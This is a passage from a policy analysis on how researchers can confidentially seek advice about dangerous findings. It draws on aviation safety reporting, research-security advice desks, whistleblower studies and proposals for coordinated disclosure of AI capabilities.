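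Investors panicked. Bitcoin, which relies on digital signatures to establish who can spend a coin, lost more than 20% of its value, and the cryptocurrency Ethereum fell 15%, according to Wheatley. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. By Saturday a US official was assuring Axios that people didn't need to hoard food. Anyone who knew about the NSA's warning in advance could have made a lot of money by betting against bitcoin. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but advisers on such a finding should at least have to promise not to trade on it.

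The official reassurances also left a rival fewer systems to search, because the companies ruled out the post-quantum standards and the *Financial Times*' sources ruled out RSA-2048. The warning was an idea hazard, since every capable laboratory could learn from it that AI could find weaknesses in cryptography now in use. This disclosure would have been hard to avoid, because few organisations would speed up an expensive change without a reason.

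### Can anyone contain this research?

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made a similar argument in an essay for Fortune. Anthropic and OpenAI paraphrased her in their statement as saying that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two companies want to continue this research, so they had an interest in citing her, but each found weaknesses without the other's help, which supports her argument.

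The research is also hard to separate from ordinary mathematics. OpenAI had recently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The Cryptography Incident Review Group notes that ordinary computers could already attack structured lattices slightly faster as a result. Chen's order covered mathematical and algorithmic problems that might break cryptography, but a researcher can't always tell in advance which problems those are. George Davida objected to the 1981 scheme for much the same reason.

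VandeHei reported that some officials also fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on cracking encryption. This is a better argument for secrecy than the hope that nobody else will find the weaknesses, because a thief gets a finished method at once, while a rival who has only heard that a weakness exists may spend months searching for it. But the fear of theft mainly justifies better security and restricting access to a few people. A pause limits how much more there is to steal, but doesn't protect what the companies have already found.

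The pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the company has lost about two-thirds of its lead. The comparison is rough, because a lead in general ability may not be a lead in breaking ciphers, and Anthropic could keep improving its models in other areas during the pause. The companies have also stopped looking for weaknesses that they could warn defenders about.

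The clearance rule would cause a more immediate problem, because American AI companies employ experts from many countries and the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens. Reuters' other source said some foreign cryptographers' work might be classified, which would bar them from reading it. Something similar had happened earlier in the year, when the administration briefly cut off access to Mythos for foreigners, including some of its inventors (The Inquirer, 2026).

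Such a rule could also damage the new review group. At least five of its 21 members work entirely outside the United States, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. If only people with clearances could see a serious discovery, the group would have to divide itself by nationality or stop reviewing the discoveries that most needed its advice. The NSA has excellent cryptographers, but the public would lose a source of opinions from outside both the agency and the companies.

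Soghoian also objected, in a remark Wheatley quotes, that because the NSA both protects communications and spies on them, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the agency's public conduct looks more like protection. It urged everyone to abandon the weak systems, which will eventually make its own eavesdropping harder, and it briefed a foreign ally. But a right to a first look would give it a period when it knew of a weakness and defenders didn't. The reported proposals don't include a deadline for telling defenders.

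The best argument for keeping the weakness secret temporarily is that defenders can use the time to replace the weak cryptography. A replacement already exists, and people can install it without learning what is wrong with the old system. Kaminsky's 2008 repair to the internet's naming system had the same advantage. This advantage also let the NSA warn the whole world while keeping the method to itself. That would be impossible with most software flaws, because the repair reveals the flaw.

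However, the time has to be long enough for defenders to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their move to post-quantum cryptography forward by several years, but still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027, although their critical systems will be ready sooner. Most organisations have less money and fewer experts. If Chinese companies are about 90 days behind, and that gap applies to cryptography, they could find the same weaknesses before even the fastest defenders have finished.

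Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. Martin notes that some encrypted data collected today could still be damaging if an enemy read it in ten years. Those messages stay protected only if hostile parties don't know the method or can't afford to use it, so the companies have a reason to keep the details secret long after the migration is over.

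## What makes researchers trust a channel enough to use it?

People are more likely to use a confidential channel if whoever runs it can't punish them. The evidence for this comes mainly from American aviation. Pilots largely ignored a safety reporting scheme run by their regulator, but they and their colleagues have since sent more than 2.3 million reports to NASA, which can't punish them. Evidence from a Dutch advice desk for universities indicates that people may also stop using a channel if the answers are slow or vague. Much less is known about researchers who fear that their own results are dangerous.

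### Why pilots trusted NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, as NASA's *ASRS* explains.

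The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a national reporting programme in 1975. It promised not to discipline most people who reported, but it received few reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces part of the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose contributors believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Pilots were also reluctant to describe their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences.

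The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers wanted to study human error. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the scheme after the FAA removed the names of airlines and aircraft models from the planned database. They also joined a committee that advises NASA on how to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, and its supporters later told Congress that the number of reports had risen about tenfold. Since the FAA had already offered to waive punishment, the increase is good evidence that the recipient mattered, although the organisations' support probably helped too.

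### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or hazard on a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the national accident investigators, with the names still attached, and inform the FAA in both cases.
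3. If a hazard is urgent, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA returns the strip as proof that the person reported, and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.
6. Selected reports go into a public database. Pilots joke about the busy "Airport ZZZ", which replaces the real names of airports there, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

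The FAA says nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. That is an impressive record, though the FAA funds the system and is not an independent source.

Collecting the reports in one place also lets NASA notice patterns. In the 1970s a pilot near Las Vegas reported that a controller had directed him at 3,500 feet through an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. Another pilot had reported the same problem, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

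This process would protect an AI engineer less well than a pilot. NASA can publish a pilot's report because the hazard isn't secret and deleting a few names usually hides who wrote the report. If only a dozen people know about a training method, describing it could identify the engineer. Companies can also search for the source of a leak. AIWI describes how OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out which employees could have leaked information to journalists.

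### How much immunity people need

A pilot who reports breaking a rule gets only partial immunity. The FAA can't use the report for enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the agency learns about the violation in another way, it can still record it, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all these conditions are met:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal incompetence
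- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

Until 1979 the protection was broader, because one report shielded everyone involved in an incident. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, wanted to abolish the protection. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

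Bond's plan would have kept the reports confidential, but the president of the main airline pilots' union warned that the FAA would build cases against people who reported. Pilots already distrusted the agency, so they were unlikely to appreciate a fine legal distinction.

The compromise that followed limited immunity to the person who reported and removed it for people with earlier violations. Reporting kept growing, from more than 5,000 reports a year before the change (Eisenbraun) to about 32,000 a year by the late 1990s (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1997). More air traffic and greater awareness of the system may explain some of the growth, but the narrower immunity evidently didn't drive most people away.

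Removing immunity altogether may discourage reporting. The FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971. After it revoked immunity, reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. This account comes from people defending immunity before Congress, but it is the closest thing to an experiment on the question. In a 2025 filing, NASA predicted a significant loss of safety data if the protections ended.

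### What report numbers can't measure

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The totals also don't measure how dangerous flying is. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, and had almost recovered by 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports NASA's favourable interpretation of that recovery, but a rise could also mean that more things were going wrong. Voluntary reports come only from people who noticed a problem and chose to describe it, so they can't show how many others kept quiet. For the same reason, a consultation channel that receives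 few questions may be distrusted, unknown, or rarely needed.

NASA (2021) stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. It isn't a consultation channel either, since a reporter gets a receipt and perhaps a phone call, but no advice on what to do next. ASRS therefore provides a lot of evidence about what makes people willing to disclose a problem, but little about what makes them return for advice.

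### The Dutch and British advice desks

The Dutch government opened a national contact point for knowledge security in January 2022. It gives universities and research institutes non-binding advice on whether foreign partners, staff or funders might acquire sensitive knowledge or exert hidden influence. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency runs the contact point and answers simple questions. It passes harder ones to a team from several ministries, which can draw on the intelligence services. The government chose this agency over an enforcement body such as customs so that institutions would be more willing to ask.

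de Boer, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Weerbare wetenschap*, an independent evaluation, counted 613 requests that the desk had handled by November 2025. That is more than 150 a year from at most 99 institutions, whereas Germany's ethics committees for security-relevant research have about 16 cases a year from more than 300. The comparison is loose, because most of the Dutch questions concerned appointments and international partnerships, which are far more common than dangerous results.

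Requests to the desk fell from a peak of 73 in the second quarter of 2023 to 30 in the last quarter of 2024. The evaluators attribute the fall to institutions learning to answer the easier questions themselves. But many institutions told the evaluators that the advice was too slow, too generic and no better than their own analysis, and some had stopped using the desk. The fall probably reflects both this learning and dissatisfaction with the advice.

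The advice was vague partly because the desk has no legal authority to process personal data, so institutions have to remove anything that could identify a person. The government's experts often receive only a country, an institution and a field of research, so they can give only general advice. Third Opinion's abstract questions could cause the same problem. The institutions wanted a regular contact who knew their circumstances, and a quick informal conversation before making a formal request. In June 2026 the education ministry decided to turn the desk into a centre with more expertise in sensitive technology and in export and sanctions law, according to Dialogic's *Evaluation Knowledge Security Desk* (2026).

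An individual researcher has little privacy from her own institution, because almost every question reaches the desk through the institution's knowledge-security coordinator. The evaluators read 20 anonymised cases but couldn't find out what the institutions did after receiving advice, so they couldn't show directly that the desk had prevented any harm.

Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team, part of the government's science department, also advises institutions on national-security risks in international research. De Boer and colleagues describe British support as more closely tied to the security services, and note that Britain also requires some foreign researchers to pass a security check. They think the British system can make more use of intelligence about threats. This may make the advice more specific, but a researcher might hesitate to discuss a colleague with a government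 that could bar that colleague from the laboratory. De Boer and colleagues compare how the two systems are organised, which doesn't show which one researchers trust more.

### What keeps people from speaking up

Security researchers often worry about lawsuits. In 2016 a group convened by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, surveyed about 400 of them on how they report software flaws. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a software maker. Seventy percent expected regular communication about a flaw they reported, but only 15% expected payment. The respondents were volunteers, and the question was about what might deter them, so the survey doesn't show how many had kept a flaw to themselves.

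Life scientists may not ask for advice because they don't realise they have anything to ask about. In seminars in many countries during the 2000s, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert found that few participants had thought much about how others might misuse their work. In 2009 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science published a survey sent to 10,000 of the association's members in the life sciences. About 15% of those who replied said they had already acted on concerns about misuse, for instance by dropping a project or collaboration, or by withholding some results. Fewer than a quarter replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. Even so, some scientists were evidently taking precautions without any rule requiring them to.

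AIWI reports that many insiders at AI companies don't know about or trust their internal channels. It has also published 22 cases from AI and large technology companies. The six insiders it names all tried internal channels first. Sixteen other cases, disclosed between March 2025 and February 2026, reached the public through anonymous conversations with journalists. AIWI chose the 22 from more than 70 cases it had reviewed, so they show what can happen but not how often.

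Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020. Half first told someone inside their organisation and half an outsider, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least two-thirds first spoke up within a year of discovering the problem.

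Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The figures are ranges because the facts are unclear in some cases. Between 20% and 30% were unjustly dismissed, and 43% to 57% suffered harm to their careers. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported, so doubt discouraged them as well as fear.

These figures don't measure how risky it is for an engineer to ask for advice. The lists contain people who became well known for alleging wrongdoing and leave out anyone who asked privately, was reassured and went back to work. Suppose 1,000 employees seek advice, 20 of them become public whistleblowers, and 12 of those 20 suffer retaliation. A sample of famous cases would show a retaliation rate of 60%, but if nobody else suffered retaliation, the rate among everyone who asked would be 1.2%. The sample could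 also miss people whose employers pushed them out quietly, so the true rate is unknown.

Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards famous and successful cases and think it explains much of the low rate of anonymity. They point out that the shift from internal to external reports matches earlier research with different samples. That agreement makes the shift more credible than the retaliation rate.

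### Which features matter most

| Feature | Best evidence | Data or plausibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from punishment | Near-miss reports collapsed after the FAA revoked immunity | Data, from interested witnesses |
| Independence | Pilots used NASA's system after ignoring the FAA's | Data, but other things changed too |
| Secrecy | People tell ASRS about mistakes they hide from others | Mostly plausibility |
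| Expertise | Some Dutch institutions stopped asking when the advice added little | Data from interviews |
| Speed | Dutch institutions complained about delays | Data from interviews |
| An answer back | Most security researchers expected regular communication | Data on expectations, not behaviour |
| Control over what happens next | Dutch institutions value advice that isn't binding | Mostly plausibility |

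Secrecy is almost certainly important, but its effect is hard to measure because ASRS has always offered it. In 1979 a NASA official told Congress that 70% of the reports in the database revealed human error, and that people often admitted mistakes they wouldn't tell anyone else about. But he was defending his own system, and the people who reported had immunity as well as secrecy.

NASA considers feedback far more important than efficient data collection, and sends out a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports. The newsletter probably encourages people to keep reporting, but nobody has tested what would happen without it. An engineer worried about her experiment would need a direct reply, because she can't decide whether to continue until somebody answers her.

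Leaving the decision to the researcher isn't enough to attract people, since Germany's committees do this and still receive few questions. People may also not want to decide every question themselves. Dutch institutions liked being free to weigh most risks themselves, but when a case involved sanctions or export controls, they wanted an authoritative answer about what the law allowed.

Some of these features conflict. The people who know most about a danger often work for an organisation with its own interest in it, such as the NSA in cryptography. An adviser who knows less about the case can reveal less, but will also give a vaguer answer. The evidence suggests that researchers try a channel mainly because it offers protection and independence, and return if they learn something from the advice that they couldn't have worked out themselves.

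### When an adviser should break a confidence

Suppose an adviser concludes that a result could kill thousands of people, and the researcher intends to publish it anyway. Warning someone might save lives, but it would break the adviser's promise of confidentiality, and other researchers may then decide never to seek advice.

Psychotherapists have faced this problem for decades. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other states adopted a similar duty, while some permit therapists to give a warning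 but don't require it.

These duties may have deterred some people from seeking help. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted them at different times, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Such a duty might lead patients to avoid treatment or say less, and therapists to turn away people who seem violent. The effect is surprisingly large, given that most killers aren't in therapy, and other differences between the states could explain part of it. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn always saves lives.

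The same could happen with dangerous research. Suppose 100 researchers each have results that pose a grave danger. If a channel promises complete secrecy, all of them ask for advice, and 90 follow it and contain the danger. The adviser can do nothing about the other ten. If the channel reserves the right to warn someone, it may be able to contain every danger it hears about. But if more than ten researchers stay away as a result, and do nothing about the danger themselves, the exception does more harm than good.

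American lawyers have a narrower rule. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which states can adapt, a lawyer may reveal a client's information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if the client has committed no crime. In the association's example, a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply, and the lawyer may tell the authorities if people are in danger of serious illness. The lawyer may reveal only what seems necessary. The model rule doesn't require disclosure, but some states do.

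In Britain, the General Medical Council lets doctors disclose a patient's information without consent if keeping it secret would expose others to death or serious harm. Doctors should normally tell the patient first, if that is safe and practical.

Dangerous research rarely fits these rules neatly, because it may have no identifiable victim, and the harm may depend on what a stranger does years later. A standard of "reasonably certain" harm would exclude many information hazards, but a lower standard would let an adviser break almost any confidence. ASRS avoids this judgement by naming in advance the categories it excludes from confidentiality, so a pilot can tell before writing that NASA will refer a report of an accident. Third Opinion avoids it by promising never to act without the person's consent, which is easy to understand but leaves the adviser unable to respond to an emergency.

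A channel that makes exceptions to confidentiality should at least explain them before anyone shares details. The adviser may also need help deciding whether an exception applies. The American Bar Association's confidentiality rule lets lawyers reveal enough of a client's information to get legal advice about their own duties. An adviser on dangerous research might need a similar right to consult another expert, who would also have to keep the information secret.

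## How could a channel handle findings about AI capabilities?

A channel for AI findings would have to judge a dangerous method in secret and warn defenders without telling them how it works. This is possible because defenders can often prepare for a new ability without knowing how someone produced it. The most complete plan for such a channel, from 2024, would have reported dangerous abilities to the US government. Most of the institutions it relied on have since changed, and it did not cover training methods like the engineer's.

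### The 2024 proposal

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapts the process for disclosing software flaws to the capabilities of AI models. An AI company, an evaluator it has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher can report a finding to a single coordinator. The coordinator identifies the kind of danger and forwards the report to a working group of defenders. A government agency leads each group, which covers one danger, such as biological weapons or loss of control. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more go to the president and the National Security Council.

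Under the proposal, Congress would require the developers of the most powerful models to report, because companies might otherwise keep quiet for fear of leaks and bad publicity. Everyone else could use an online form. The proposal budgeted $8 million a year for 15 staff, who would handle 100 to 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, each would get about three and a half working days from one person.

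The proposal listed four possible government hosts for the channel. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already collected some reports from AI companies. The US AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce, would have the expertise and had no regulatory power. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, was used to sharing warnings with companies, and an Energy Department office could use classified laboratories. If none of them took the job, a body like CERT/CC could do it without a new law and might be able to hire more easily.

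In the proposal's cyber scenario, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council, and the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them fixed, so a hostile country that builds a similar model a year later achieves little with it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has since tried something similar without a government coordinator, and has found flaws much faster than developers can fix them.

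In the biological scenario, academics testing a design tool before its release get it to propose workable pathogens. They expect others to have a similar tool within six to 12 months. Government scientists check the designs in a defence laboratory. Agencies ask the developer to restrict access, help DNA companies improve their screening, and explore using the tool to design vaccines. If the developer ignores the academics, they can go to the coordinator themselves.

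Both scenarios concern something a model can do. Under the proposal, reports should leave out training data and training techniques, because thieves would want them, and agencies shouldn't collect insights into how to achieve an ability. This is sensible when the danger is a particular model, but the engineer's finding is itself a training technique. She could report that a mid-sized model now scores as well as a specialist, and the coordinator could warn people, but nobody there could tell her whether the method would work on other models.

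### What is left of it

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. The AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. The center has stopped publishing its test results. Two former officials said its managers had recently been told to report informally to the White House.

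CISA's role has shrunk too. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project.

The executive order of June 2026 created two arrangements. One was a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the order put the Treasury in charge of it, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). When the clearinghouse launched as Gold Eagle, SC Media noted that officials hadn't said which agency would run it from day to day. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government had oversold it, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

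The order also set up a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participating companies offer the most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it had not published them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes.

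| Part of the 2024 proposal | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordinator for dangerous abilities | No federal one; Gold Eagle covers software flaws |
| Mandatory reports | No federal duty; California requires reports of some incidents |
| Working groups of defenders | No public sign of a system covering every danger |
| Government testing of models | Exists, but is voluntary and largely secret |
| Common standard for reports | Only preliminary industry advice, on biology |
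| Company intake for outside researchers | Exists at some companies, mainly for flaws in their own products |
| Protection for people who report | Partial, and mostly under state law |

Proposals for hotlines have made little progress. The chemists who found that their software could design nerve agents suggested one in 2022. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and an independent expert body. According to the 2024 proposal, the government's existing hotlines don't normally have AI experts to answer them.

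### Why a capability is harder to fix than a flaw

Even a well-funded coordinator couldn't treat most capability findings as CERT/CC treats a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which examines when publication helps attackers more than defenders. That depends on whether each side can use the knowledge and whether they would have got it anyway. Defenders also need people to work on a remedy, a remedy that works, and an easy way to spread it.

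Software usually does well on these tests. A maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw, and computers install it automatically. AI does worse because its misuse often exploits ordinary human habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on everybody's calls.

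Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a flaw in locks that is closer to the engineer's case. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. The engineer's method would work on models that people have already downloaded, which nobody can recall.

Publishing a difficult result most helps attackers of intermediate skill, because beginners can't use it and the best laboratories may find it themselves. For the engineer's method, these attackers would be small groups that can retrain a downloaded model but don't do original research. If someone turned her code into an easy-to-use tool, beginners would benefit too.

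Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They relied on reasoning and a few examples, and the contrast between the two fields has since weakened. Maintainers now receive reports of more software flaws than they can fix, while a replacement is ready for the encryption affected by the 2026 weaknesses. A channel should therefore check what defence exists for each finding, whatever its field.

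The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, noted that if someone invents a way to make realistic fake videos, it is unclear whom they should tell. The inventor could tell researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and searching for the right people may reveal that the method exists.

### GPT-2 and the first publication norms

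In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure, a practice borrowed from software security. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

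Critics used the same comparison to argue for openness. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, released his company's language model in full and argued that defenders needed access to such tools. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several.

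Another student, Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, had announced in June that he would release his own copy. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. This informal consultation worked, but it had no effect on the Brown students, who released their copy two months later. Any of the three students could publish, so whether a copy came out depended on the least worried of them.

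GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, so the episode is weak evidence about how staged release would work for a dangerous model. Staged release also soon mattered less, because OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access to it, and other leading companies did much the same with their best models.

The Partnership on AI tried to develop norms for the whole field. One of its ideas was close to a consultation channel. A pool of specialists, bound by strict confidentiality agreements, would advise on difficult publication decisions. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, including earlier review inside companies and separate risk panels at conferences. It also suggested exploring an AI version of NSABB, the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, but noted that NSABB covers only one country and had reversed its own advice.

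Conferences adopted the easiest of these ideas. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors to describe the broader impacts of their work, and the next year it moved the question into a checklist. The expert pool and the advisory board seem to have remained proposals. The norms also focused on publication, but the engineer needs advice long before then.

### Four places the engineer could take her method

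Suppose the engineer could choose between a company committee, a government agency, a coordinator and an anonymous question service.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that every leading AI company set up a committee with at least one member each from its safety, governance and security teams. Researchers could approach the committee early, especially before a large training run, and it might have two weeks to answer. Its members could read the engineer's code and rerun her test, though they would have to hire a virologist to assess findings about viruses. But her employer would profit from a cheap training method, and Wasil and colleagues warn that members might fear retaliation for opposing something the company's leaders wanted. The company could keep the method secret, but that wouldn't protect anyone if another laboratory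 found it.

An agency could judge the virus work better. CAISSI could test the model, and other officials know which steps real weapons programmes have failed at. The agency would have fewer people who could judge the method, since $10 million pays for only 25 staff at the salaries assumed in the 2024 proposal. The new classified test wouldn't help either, because it measures skill at cyberattack. A security agency might also want the method for its own models. But the government could warn DNA companies and pay for vaccines, which her employer probably wouldn't do.

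A coordinator like CERT/CC would gain little from the method, but some of the defenders it alerted might be rival AI companies. It would therefore be safer for the engineer to describe only the ability. DNA companies could then check their customers more strictly. Developers of downloadable models could test how easily their next model learns virus work, and perhaps leave some virology out of its training data. The coordinator would need to recruit outside experts to judge the method.

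Third Opinion's experts could tell her whether such a test score is alarming, but they couldn't judge a method they hadn't seen. They might use her question in their own research, and no defender would hear about the danger unless she agreed. But Third Opinion is the only one of the four she could use this week without involving her employer or a government. She would probably do best to ask the abstract question there first, then take the answer to her company's safety staff.

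### A workable design

A better channel would let outside experts see the method legally. To allow this, AI companies would have to sign a standing agreement that any employee may consult the channel in confidence. The channel also needs to serve many companies. When Kosoy asked AI safety researchers for a shared policy on dangerous results in *Needed* (2020), one commenter pointed out that asking senior colleagues only moves the problem from the least careful person to the least careful organisation.

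The procedure could work like this:

1. The finder sends a short form without technical details. It says whether the finding is an ability, a method or a discovery, what subject it concerns, who else knows, and whether anyone is about to publish.
2. Within two working days, a staff member advises her on what to pause for now and sends her a list of possible advisers. They have declared their employers, investments and current research, and she can reject any of them.
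3. Two or three advisers examine the finding. They have promised not to share it, trade on it, or work on anything similar for a year. Each sees only the part he or she needs.
4. They reply within 14 days, in writing. They give their reasons, record any disagreement, and say what evidence would change their minds. The finder decides what to do.
5. If someone needs to prepare, the advisers draft a warning that describes the ability and leaves out the method. The finder approves the wording and a date for sending it. The channel can act without her consent only in emergencies that its terms define in advance.

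The first reply to the engineer might tell her to stop scaling up the method and to move the weights off shared servers. A virologist would then read her model's answers, without seeing the code, to check whether they would help a beginner or only repeat textbooks. A machine-learning researcher would read the code and might propose trying the method on other models with a harmless subject, such as brewing. This could show whether the method works on them without creating another model with expertise in viruses.

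The panel is small because, by the earlier estimate, two or three independent advisers give most of the benefit before the risk of leaks outweighs it. The deadline is a compromise. At Commey's illustrative rates, a sophisticated adversary has about a 4% chance of obtaining a substitute for a withheld capability in 14 days. Advisers would need security clearances only for classified material, since requiring them for everything would exclude most foreign experts.

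Advisers would be most reluctant to promise not to work on anything similar. A leading researcher might refuse to give up a promising subject for a year, and a retired one would gradually fall behind the field. The channel would have to pay advisers well and replace them often.

A time-stamped record, like the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, could protect the engineer's claim to her discovery. Wasil and colleagues suggest storing the write-up privately until another team publishes the same finding. The physicist Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram. Someone would have to decide when two results were similar enough to count as the same, and the two teams would probably still share the credit.

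### Who should run it

| Host | Who could judge a method | Main conflict of interest | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Few AI specialists, but experts with classified knowledge | Security agencies may want the ability | Can warn many defenders and compel some |
| University institute | Academics and recruited specialists | Its funders, and its advisers' own research | Good where it already has contacts |
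| Industry association | The most up-to-date experts | Members could profit from each other's methods | Fast among members, poor outside |
| International body | Specialists from many countries | Rivalry between governments | Wide, but export rules may restrict details |

A university institute looks like the best place to start a channel. The Federation of American Scientists suggests several federally funded research centres as independent assessors of AI models, including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. Such centres have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. The Software Engineering Institute also has decades of practice at telling companies about security flaws in their products. But the Defense Department sponsors it, so a researcher who distrusts the US government might distrust the institute too. A separate fund with several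 donors would help, as would a written rule that sponsors can't see researchers' questions.

An industry association would have better experts, and the Frontier Model Forum already brings the companies together, but its members would have to show competitors their best methods. The 2024 proposal found that companies were already reluctant to share test results, because they feared leaks and weren't sure competition law allowed it.

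An international body would in principle suit the problem, since a method found in California works equally well in Beijing, but it would take years to negotiate. A few national channels could start sooner by warning each other about AI capabilities without sharing the methods that produce them.

### Rivals, delays and gatekeepers

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers shouldn't excuse publication by saying that someone else will soon publish, because everyone in the field could say the same. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good argument about publishing, but it doesn't justify a long pause, because a rival may find the same method within weeks. If others are close, the advisers should spend less effort on secrecy and warn defenders immediately. Advisers at a shared channel might be the first to know, because two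 finders could bring them the same method. They couldn't tell either finder about the other, but they could tell both that they had little time.

Fourteen days is also a long time in AI research. The Partnership on AI worried that researchers would avoid a slow review, and that a competitor would launch its own system while a careful company waited. Quick interim advice would reduce the first problem, because the engineer could continue most of her work and stop only the experiments that improve the method. The second problem is harder to solve, because a company that is behind its competitors may refuse to wait even two weeks, and a channel that can only advise cannot make it wait.

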